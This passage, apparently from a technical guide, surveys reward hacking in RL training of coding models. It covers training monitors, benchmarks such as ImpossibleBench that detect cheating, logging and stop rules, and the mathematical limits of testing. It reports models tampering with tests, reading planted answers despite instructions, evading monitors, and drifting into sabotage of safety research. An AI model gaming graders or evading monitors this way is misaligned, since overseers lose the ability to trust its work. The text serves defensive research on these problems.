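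To discourage the remaining shortcuts, the team added a monitor that reads the record of each rollout, including commands, network access, Git operations, files and the final patch. If the record matches a listed suspicious pattern, such as opening the original pull request, the monitor triggers a penalty on the relevant part of the model's text. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, mostly ones that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

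The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. Passes that set off the monitor are labeled "hacked", and the rest are labeled "clean". The column for all passes adds the two together.

| Benchmark | All passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.84% → 65.68% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.49% → 67.17% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% |
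| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.04% → 50.40% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% |
| Average | 68.79% → 61.09% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% |

The model trained without the monitor had the best overall pass rate on every benchmark, so anyone choosing by that rate alone would have picked it. Late in its training, however, clean passes fell sharply while its code kept passing the tests.

An important weakness of these results is that the monitor that shaped the training was also used to label passes as "clean". A shortcut it misses counts as a clean pass, and an innocent search that matches a pattern counts as a hack. Weak tests can also let incorrect code through as a clean pass. The drop in hacked passes is too large to dismiss, but labels from people, or from a monitor not used in training, would better show how much the model improved.

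### Why the two studies differ

Zhang's models wrote one short function per attempt and had nothing to search. Their incorrect solutions that passed the tests looked like honest attempts. Rewarding such a mistake teaches the model little it can use elsewhere, because the mistake usually helps on only one problem. The Qwen Team's agents worked through many steps in a real project and sometimes had access to the answer. Searching for an existing fix can succeed on thousands of tasks, so each reward strengthens a habit that is useful almost everywhere. This explanation is an inference, since neither study varied these conditions separately.

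The studies also measured different things. Zhang trained one model with weak tests and another with strong tests, then scored both on new problems. The Qwen Team compared training with and without a monitor, and subtracted the passes that the monitor flagged. A builder can expect limited harm from a few weak tests on short, self-contained problems, but should not assume the same for agents with tools.

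Fine-tuning on solutions that cheat can also lead a model to hack during later reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their arithmetic puzzle, where tampering with the test file earned full reward, and only two learned to hack. They then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. All of these solutions had passed the tests, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the larger models reached hacking rates of 80–90%, while one of similar size barely hacked. As the affected models hacked more, they produced fewer correct solutions. Passing the tests is therefore not enough to qualify an attempt as training data. The wrong fixes that Rajan found in released datasets had all passed too, but most were not tampering, so they may do less harm.

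### When hacking affects other behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gave a model information about several hacks, either in its prompt or through training documents, and then trained it on real coding environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. Preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting* each prevented it. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but no longer learns to associate hacking with bad behaviour in general.

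Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the available hacks in the prompt. By the end of training, the model hacked nearly every time. They then measured its behaviour in other scenarios, including one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

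They also tried to achieve the same result before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers about hacking were then favourable, but after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which is worse than with no precaution. A model's statements about hacking are evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from hacking.

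The effect doesn't always appear. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 learned to reward hack often in a varied set of coding environments but showed almost no misalignment outside them. It is also unclear whether honest mistakes that pass weak tests could have this effect, since they don't resemble cheating. The possibility that tampering has this effect is a reason for builders to treat confirmed tampering more seriously than an equal number of ordinary false positives.

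### Penalising hacks, discarding them or reframing them

If a monitor detects a hack during training, the builder has to decide what to do with that rollout. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a study listed at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared several options. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with a deliberate flaw that let submitted code replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in about 0.1% of attempts. It found the flaw within 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked about 79% of the time.

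They tested three responses, using three seeds for each:

- A *penalty* lowers the reward of any rollout that the monitor flags.
- *Screening* leaves flagged rollouts out of the update.
- *Inoculation prompting* presents the hack as acceptable during training, and the researchers remove that prompt afterwards.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these methods both learned to code at least as well as one trained without the flaw. Screening was slightly weaker because it removes successful hacks without discouraging related behaviour. Attempts that solved the problem and also replaced the test function stayed in the training data and became more common.

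Real monitors make mistakes. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A language model monitor caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks during training but was right only about half the time overall. Using it to apply penalties still gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, two of the three runs learned to hack. Both methods noticeably hurt coding performance because many honest solutions lost their reward or were dropped from the update.

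Inoculation prompting gave mixed results here. In some runs, the model rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, but in others it hacked almost every time. These results don't contradict Anthropic's finding, which was about whether hacking spreads to other behaviour. A builder who wants working code needs the model to stop hacking, so inoculation prompting can't replace a better grader.

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%, so a single run with little hacking is weak evidence that an intervention works.

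*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better-designed monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to zero in two other environments, but that models can learn to evade accurate monitors. It also reports that adding easier problems can reduce hacking, which fits the calculation above because easier problems give honest solutions a larger share of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* replaces the monitor with a penalty for drifting from the model's original predictions on the text of the task, while leaving its answers free to change. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

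### Tasks where cheating is certain to show

A monitor's verdict on an ordinary task can always be wrong. The builder can get stronger evidence from tasks designed so that some form of cheating leaves an unmistakable trace.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the description. For `merge`, a changed test might require `[[1,2],[5,7]]` to give `[[1,7]]`. No program can satisfy both the description and the test, and the agent has instructions to follow the description, so any pass counts as cheating. A second version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so even an agent that trusted the tests could not pass both with ordinary code.

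A model wrote the test changes. For repository tasks, the researchers checked that both the reference solution and an empty patch failed the changed tests. They discarded 8.8% of the single changed tests and 3.4% of the contradictory pairs because the reference solution or the empty patch passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks with one changed test and on 54% of those with a contradictory pair of tests, but on only 2.9% of short contest problems with one changed test. On contest problems with contradictory pairs, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test reduced cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% when given the same instruction. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero.

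Builders can also use the benchmark to measure how well a monitor detects cheating, because every pass is a cheat. Language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on repository tasks. If a monitor that catches 42–65% of cheats flags 2% of rollouts and raises no false alarms, the true cheating rate is between about 3% and 5%.

In a *hack-verifiable environment*, the task remains solvable, but the designer plants a shortcut and records whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method with text-based games. Making a game harder generally led to more hacking. When a model played a series of ten word games and kept its memory between them, it almost always hacked again after doing so once.

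*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. It put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, with a note explaining its contents, and used file watchers to record every access. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9% but raised Gemini's to 59.8%. When the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, while Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks.

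Access records reliably show that the agent opened the files, but deciding whether that was cheating requires some judgement. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The runs with an explicit instruction are easier to interpret. The method detects only the planted shortcut, so its rates are a lower bound on hacking.

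Results from one kind of probe cannot replace results from another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four recent models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Each model cheated on 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but on no more than 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

A builder can run both kinds of task on each checkpoint, but must keep their results out of the training reward. On an impossible task, only cheating earns reward, so training on it would teach the model to cheat. Jose and Stastny built their environment from ImpossibleBench to teach a model to do this.

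### What to log

The rewards alone do not reveal which passes are wrong, so the builder needs other records and some independent checks. For every rollout, the log should contain:

- the submission, the result of each test, and the versions of the task and grader
- the random seed for any generated inputs
- commands, files opened or changed, Git operations and network requests
- crashes, timeouts and missing results
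- the monitor's verdict and any change it made to the reward

Monitoring should cover the whole rollout, not just its end. In the Terminal-Bench runs with a general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the attempt.

At regular intervals, the builder should also measure:

- the hacked share in a random sample of rewarded attempts, using fresh tests and a reviewer independent of the training monitor
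- the monitor's misses, by having someone read passes that it did not flag
- the pass rate on held-out validation tasks with stronger tests
- the cheating rate on impossible tasks and planted shortcuts

The builder should report the hacked share separately for easy and hard tasks, because an average can hide a large problem in the hard ones. A small sample is enough to find a serious fault. If 27.5% of rewarded attempts are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 96% of the time. To rule out a hacked share above 1% with 95% confidence, a reviewer who can recognise the errors would have to check about 300 rewarded attempts and find none.

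### When to stop a run

None of these studies tested a threshold for stopping, so the builder has to set limits before training and accept that they are judgements. Some signs are serious enough to stop a run at once:

- An agent has changed the grader, its inputs or the recorded reward. The separation has failed, and the same method may work on many other tasks.
- Agents are repeatedly retrieving answers from a source that the builder thought was closed.
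- A grading fault is giving reward to empty or crashed submissions.

Other signs justify a pause to investigate:

- Training reward keeps rising while the score on stronger held-out tests stays level or falls for several checkpoints.
- The hacked share exceeds the limit set for tasks of that difficulty.
- Cheating on the probe tasks rises from one checkpoint to the next.
- Tasks that the model never solved suddenly start to pass in large numbers.
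- The monitor raises fewer alarms, but independent reviewers find as many hacks as before.

A widening gap between training reward and held-out score can also have causes other than hacking. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on held-out problems. The builder should read the rewarded attempts before concluding that the model has learned to hack.

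If an update has already strengthened a hack, repairing the grader and continuing from the latest checkpoint is risky. Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that even a weak tendency to hack can grow quickly in later training. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the hack spread, and to resume only after the repaired environment passes the same release checks used before training.

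## What testing cannot guarantee

An environment that passes every release check can still reward wrong programs. More tests or better audits reduce some of this risk, but other limits remain however much work the builder does. Mathematical results define several of these limits exactly, under assumptions that a real environment may not meet.

### A wrong program for every test suite

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". For any finite list of test inputs, a program can store the right answer to each one and return something wrong for every other input, as the lookup table for `merge` did. This program and a correct one both pass the whole suite, so a grader that checks only their outputs on those inputs must give them the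 same reward. If more tests are added, a program can store those answers too, so the problem remains as long as some valid input is untested.

Researchers then looked for conditions under which a finite test would be enough. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly chosen tests can establish that a program has no errors. Their theorem concerns a test *criterion*, a rule for which sets of tests count as thorough, such as "run every line at least once". The criterion has to meet two conditions:

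- It is *reliable* if a program that passes one qualifying set of tests passes all of them.
- It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some qualifying set reveals it.

If a criterion for choosing tests is both valid and reliable, passing a single test set that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed one such set but contained an error. Validity means it would fail some other set that meets the criterion, but reliability means it would pass that set too, which is a contradiction.

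It is hard to know whether a criterion meets both conditions. Zhu, Hall and May also report Weyuker and Ostrand's objection that, for any given program, a criterion always meets at least one of them. Suppose a criterion for `merge` allows only lists that are already sorted. The version that doesn't sort passes every such test, so the criterion is reliable for that program but cannot reveal its bug.

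Tests can also miss a bug even when they run all the code. Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* describes a function that assigns people to weight categories by body-mass index, but mistakenly switches from "normal" to "overweight" at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one for each category, take every path through the code and all pass, because none of them uses an index between 21 and 25. Someone 1.8 metres tall who weighs 75 kg, with an index of about 23, would be wrongly classed as overweight.

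### No procedure decides correctness for every program

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no procedure can read each submission and find a test that exposes it for every wrong program. Such a test always exists, because a wrong program fails on at least one input.

The halting problem gives a short proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program A, whether A eventually stops. Now take the correct `merge` and alter it as follows:

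1. Given a list of k intervals, run A for k steps.
2. If A has stopped by then, return `[]`.
3. Otherwise, return the correct answer.

The altered program always finishes, and it is a correct `merge` if A never stops but wrong on every sufficiently long list if A stops. If a procedure could always pick an input that exposes a faulty program, the builder could find out whether A stops by running the altered program on the chosen inputs and checking the answers. Turing's result rules out such a procedure.

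The same construction illustrates Rice's theorem, a more general result. By this theorem, if a property of behaviour holds for some programs but not others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Merging intervals correctly is one such property. The altered `merge` also behaves exactly like the original if and only if A never stops, so no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant.

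These results apply only to procedures that must work for every program and every input. With a time limit, a grader can run a submission on all 9,724 small lists from the earlier example and determine whether it handles them correctly. A grader can also require a proof of correctness and reject submissions without one, though this will reject some correct programs.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that verification is an approximation and that it falls further behind as models improve, citing Rice's theorem in support. The theorem supports the first claim but not the second, because it holds regardless of how capable models are. Many individual tasks can still be fully checked despite the theorem.

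### How much random tests can promise

Even without certainty, a builder can bound the probability of a mistake. If a finished program fails on a share ε of inputs and the grader then draws n inputs at random, the program passes them all with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and n = 300, that is about 0.049. So a program that passes 300 random tests has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

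The 95% means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time. The share of passing programs that are good also depends on how many wrong ones the model submits, so it can be below 95%.

A model in training submits many programs. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing the 300 tests above, and the chance that at least one of 64 such programs passes is 96%.

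To cover M wrong programs at once, the builder can add up their chances. Each passes with probability at most e^(−εn), so the chance that any of them passes is at most M e^(−εn). To keep that below δ, the grader needs

n = ln(M/δ) / ε

tests. The table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Programs to cover | Random tests needed |
|---|---|
| One finished program | 300 |
| 64 finished programs | about 720 |
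| A million finished programs | about 1,700 |
| Every program of 1,000 bits | about 69,600 |
| Every program as long as the correct `merge` (about 230 characters) | about 127,000 |

The first three rows hold only if each submission is final before the grader draws the test inputs. The last two also cover programs that the model writes after reading the tests, because a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, is too short to store 69,600 answers. A fixed suite with this protection soon becomes impractical as programs get longer, and patches of 10,000 characters would require about 5.5 million tests. Drawing 1,700 fresh inputs for each grading gives the same assurance over a million submissions.

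The logarithm in the formula has a precedent in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute. If a known finite set of programs contains both the submission and the correct program, a finite number of tests can determine whether the two are equivalent. One input for each program in the set that differs from the correct one is enough, and the expected number needed is at most the logarithm of the size of the set.

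All these figures depend on three assumptions:

- *The oracle is exact.* The tests measure only the failures that the grader notices. The kernel that returned zeros for the softmax problem would pass any number of the official random inputs, because the tolerance was too loose.
- *The inputs resemble real use.* Suppose intervals touch in a third of users' lists but in only one in a thousand generated lists. A `merge` that misses shared endpoints then has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests, and it fails a third of the time in use.
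- *The program behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.* A program that recognises the grading sandbox can pass every test there and do something else for users.

Fraser and Walkinshaw explain that the distribution of inputs need not be known, but it must not change. They warn that random samples can miss behaviour that only very specific inputs trigger, so they also require the tests to run every branch of the program. A grader could apply this idea by flagging any submission that contains code no test has reached. This would flag a program with a special case for one rare input, but not the weight-category function.

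Even a correctly measured failure rate of 1% may be too high. An attacker who can choose a program's inputs can seek out the dangerous ones, however rare they are.

### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Sampling bounds describe individual programs, while training changes how often a model writes each kind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising an imperfect reward could make a model's behaviour worse. A *policy* is a complete pattern of behaviour, giving the probability of each action in each situation. Let J_proxy be a policy's average reward from the grader and J_true its average true reward. The grader is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

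J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Suppose a model can write a correct program, a wrong one that the grader accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects. This single false positive is enough that the grader can give a policy π′ a higher score than a better policy π.

| Policy | Average reward from the grader | Share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Half correct programs, half rejected ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
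| Always the accepted wrong program | 1 | 0 |

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. If every policy is possible, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that hardly ever act at random.

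The result changes if the number of policies is finite. As long as at least two policies behave differently, every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In the example, suppose the model must pick one of the three programs and always write it. The grader then never scores a worse program above a better one, although it ties the correct program with the accepted wrong one. Adding a second task removes this protection. A policy that submits accepted wrong programs for both tasks earns 2, more than the 1 earned by a policy that solves one task honestly and fails the other.

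Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict. It treats one obscure false positive the same as a trick that works on every task, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

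The looser definition comes closer to what a builder wants to know if the reference policy is the model before training. The weak MBPP tests in Zhang's experiment were hackable by the strict definition because they rewarded wrong programs, but the models trained on them still improved. Those models had not maximised the proxy, so the experiment does not settle whether the tests were hackable by the looser definition.

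### What the reward record leaves out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic grader decides the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied when training moves towards wrong responses that the grader accepts, which they call hacks, and whether anyone could tell. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They also idealise training as a smooth increase in average reward, without sampling noise.

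Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the hacked share. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), which can fall while p rises. For example, if acceptance goes from 60% to 70% while the hacked share goes from 10% to 30%, correctness drops from 54% to 49%. They prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

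p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on the sum of two effects:

- *Hack bias* is the pull of the hacks themselves. They contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this effect is never negative, and it gets stronger as the hacked share grows if nothing else changes.
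- *Correctness-to-hack leakage* is the effect of learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones, which may also favour hacks over correct responses or do the opposite. A model that learns to sort intervals moves away from both rejected programs and unsorted hacks, so the leakage is negative. If it is learning to match the tests' output format, and hacks match it even better than correct programs do, the leakage is positive.

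The hacked share grows when the sum is positive. The condition describes a single moment, and the sum can change sign later in training.

Moya and colleagues then consider an observer who has the full training record: the prompts, responses and rewards, and anything computed from them, including the model's weights. Imagine two worlds with the same grader. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The rewards are the same in both, so the updates and the records are the same too. Three limits follow from this argument:

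- *Detection.* A monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- *Identification.* Even a monitor that knows some accepted responses are wrong cannot guarantee the right label for any of them. If the correct and wrong labels trade places, the record stays the same, so in at least one of the two worlds the monitor is wrong at least half the time.
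- *Control.* No adjustment to training based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct responses, because the same swap turns each into the other. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which is a common safeguard, has this limit too.

The proofs allow any accepted response to be the wrong one, even a textbook `merge`. A reviewer who knows what merging means can rule out most of these possibilities, and a monitor that treats deleting the tests as cheating also uses outside knowledge. The limits established by the proofs therefore don't apply to monitors that use such knowledge, but they mean that a builder cannot count on finding false positives from reward curves, pass rates or gradients alone.

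An *audit* adds the missing information by giving the true label of an accepted response. Simply penalizing audited hacks can also suppress correct responses, because the same weights produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the penalty that would change how fast acceptance is growing. With that part removed, any probability the penalty takes from hacks at a given moment goes to correct responses. They prove that hacks decline if the labels are right, the audits cover every hack the model produces, and the correction is stronger than the pull towards hacks. Partial audits can also work if they change the model in roughly the same direction as full audits would.

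The first tests of the theory used small artificial choice problems in which every label was known. The grader accepted two thirds of the responses at the start.

| Hacked share at the start | Correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rose throughout |
| 30% | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | Fell throughout |

Next they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right but the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing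 a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

The result with a quarter of responses labelled is more useful, because a builder who could label every response would use those labels as the reward. But the experiment was a favourable case, because exact labels were easy to get for digit sequences and the hacks were all of one kind. In software, an audit may take an engineer hours, and reviewers often disagree about whether a patch is wrong.

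### Requirements nobody wrote down

True labels also require someone to have decided what counts as correct. Suppose two people ask for `merge` in the same words, but one is happy to install a new library and the other's company forbids it. A grader built from the description alone will grade a submission that installs a library the same way for both people, and the grade will be wrong for one of them. More tests won't help, because the task doesn't include the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

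A frame condition, which forbids changes that nobody asked for, covers some of these cases, but the builder still has to decide which changes count as unrequested. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that a reward for one narrow task is always hackable if the true reward includes everything else people care about.

*The Verification Horizon* judges a reward by whether it is practical to run at training scale, how much of the user's intent it captures, and how well it resists exploitation by the model. Tests are practical to run and fairly resistant to exploitation, but they capture only a small part of the user's intent. The Qwen Team therefore uses other rewards where appearance or usefulness matters. For web pages, an agent tries the result in a browser, which prevents the model from earning credit just for writing longer code. The team has also trained on user feedback, and its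 score on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 points. Both methods capture more of what people want, but they rely on judgements that are harder to check than a test result.

### Opportunity and disposition

Most measures a builder can take, such as a fresh sandbox, a pruned history and hidden tests, remove opportunities to cheat. A model's *disposition* to cheat is how readily it takes an opportunity when one appears. This can differ between models in the same environment. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed an instruction not to open the planted answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes opened them.

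Removing opportunities to cheat does not necessarily remove a model's disposition to cheat. Suppose one model would never cheat and another would cheat only if it saw a way to succeed. In a perfectly sealed environment, the two can produce identical rollouts and receive identical rewards, so the updates do nothing to discourage the second model's disposition. It would show only in a less secure environment, perhaps after release. Many models, however, try to cheat even when they cannot succeed. In Gui's experiment, they searched for answers that the builder had already removed. Such searches earn no reward, but they appear in a log of commands.

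Sealing the environment is still worthwhile, because successful cheating can make a model more inclined to cheat and, in some experiments, spread to other kinds of misconduct. To discourage cheating directly, training has to include attempts to cheat that the builder detects and penalises. If the monitor is imperfect, the model can instead learn to cheat without being noticed, so a low rate of alarms is poor evidence that the model is honest. The builder can get better evidence by planting shortcuts that the training monitor does not cover and checking whether the model takes them, although the model may recognise them as traps.

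### Staying ahead of the current model

These limits may not matter much in practice, because a grader only has to be better than the model it is training, and builders can improve the grader as the model improves. The Qwen Team takes this view in *The Verification Horizon*, arguing that no fixed reward stays effective and that "verification must co-evolve with the generator".

A sampling bound has to cover only the programs that the model actually submits, because a flaw that the model never finds earns it no reward. Skalse and colleagues prove only that reward hacking is possible when a model optimises an imperfect reward. The team overstates the danger of leaving the grader unchanged when it cites them for the claim that hacking is inevitable. In the choice problems of Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when the hacked share started at 10%, although nobody improved the grader.

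But the strategy works only if the builder notices when the model has found exploits that the grader misses. The reward alone cannot show this, because it rises both when the model gets better at coding and when it gets better at fooling the grader. The Qwen Team's best evidence is the steep fall in hacked passes, but the monitor used to shape the training also counted those passes. Only audits independent of that monitor could establish that the grader was still catching the model's exploits.

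The builder also has to act quickly. The model that learned to replace the test function went from almost never trying this to doing it most of the time within 200 steps, so a review every 200 steps would have come too late to prevent this.

Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise the model's wrong programs. Repairs made with a weaker model stopped many of a stronger model's attacks but far from all of them, so a builder at the frontier, who has no stronger model to use, needs to give the auditor some other advantage, such as more time than the model had, access to the reference solution, a second implementation to compare against, or a proof. Without any of these, the builder cannot tell whether the grader still catches the model's wrong programs.
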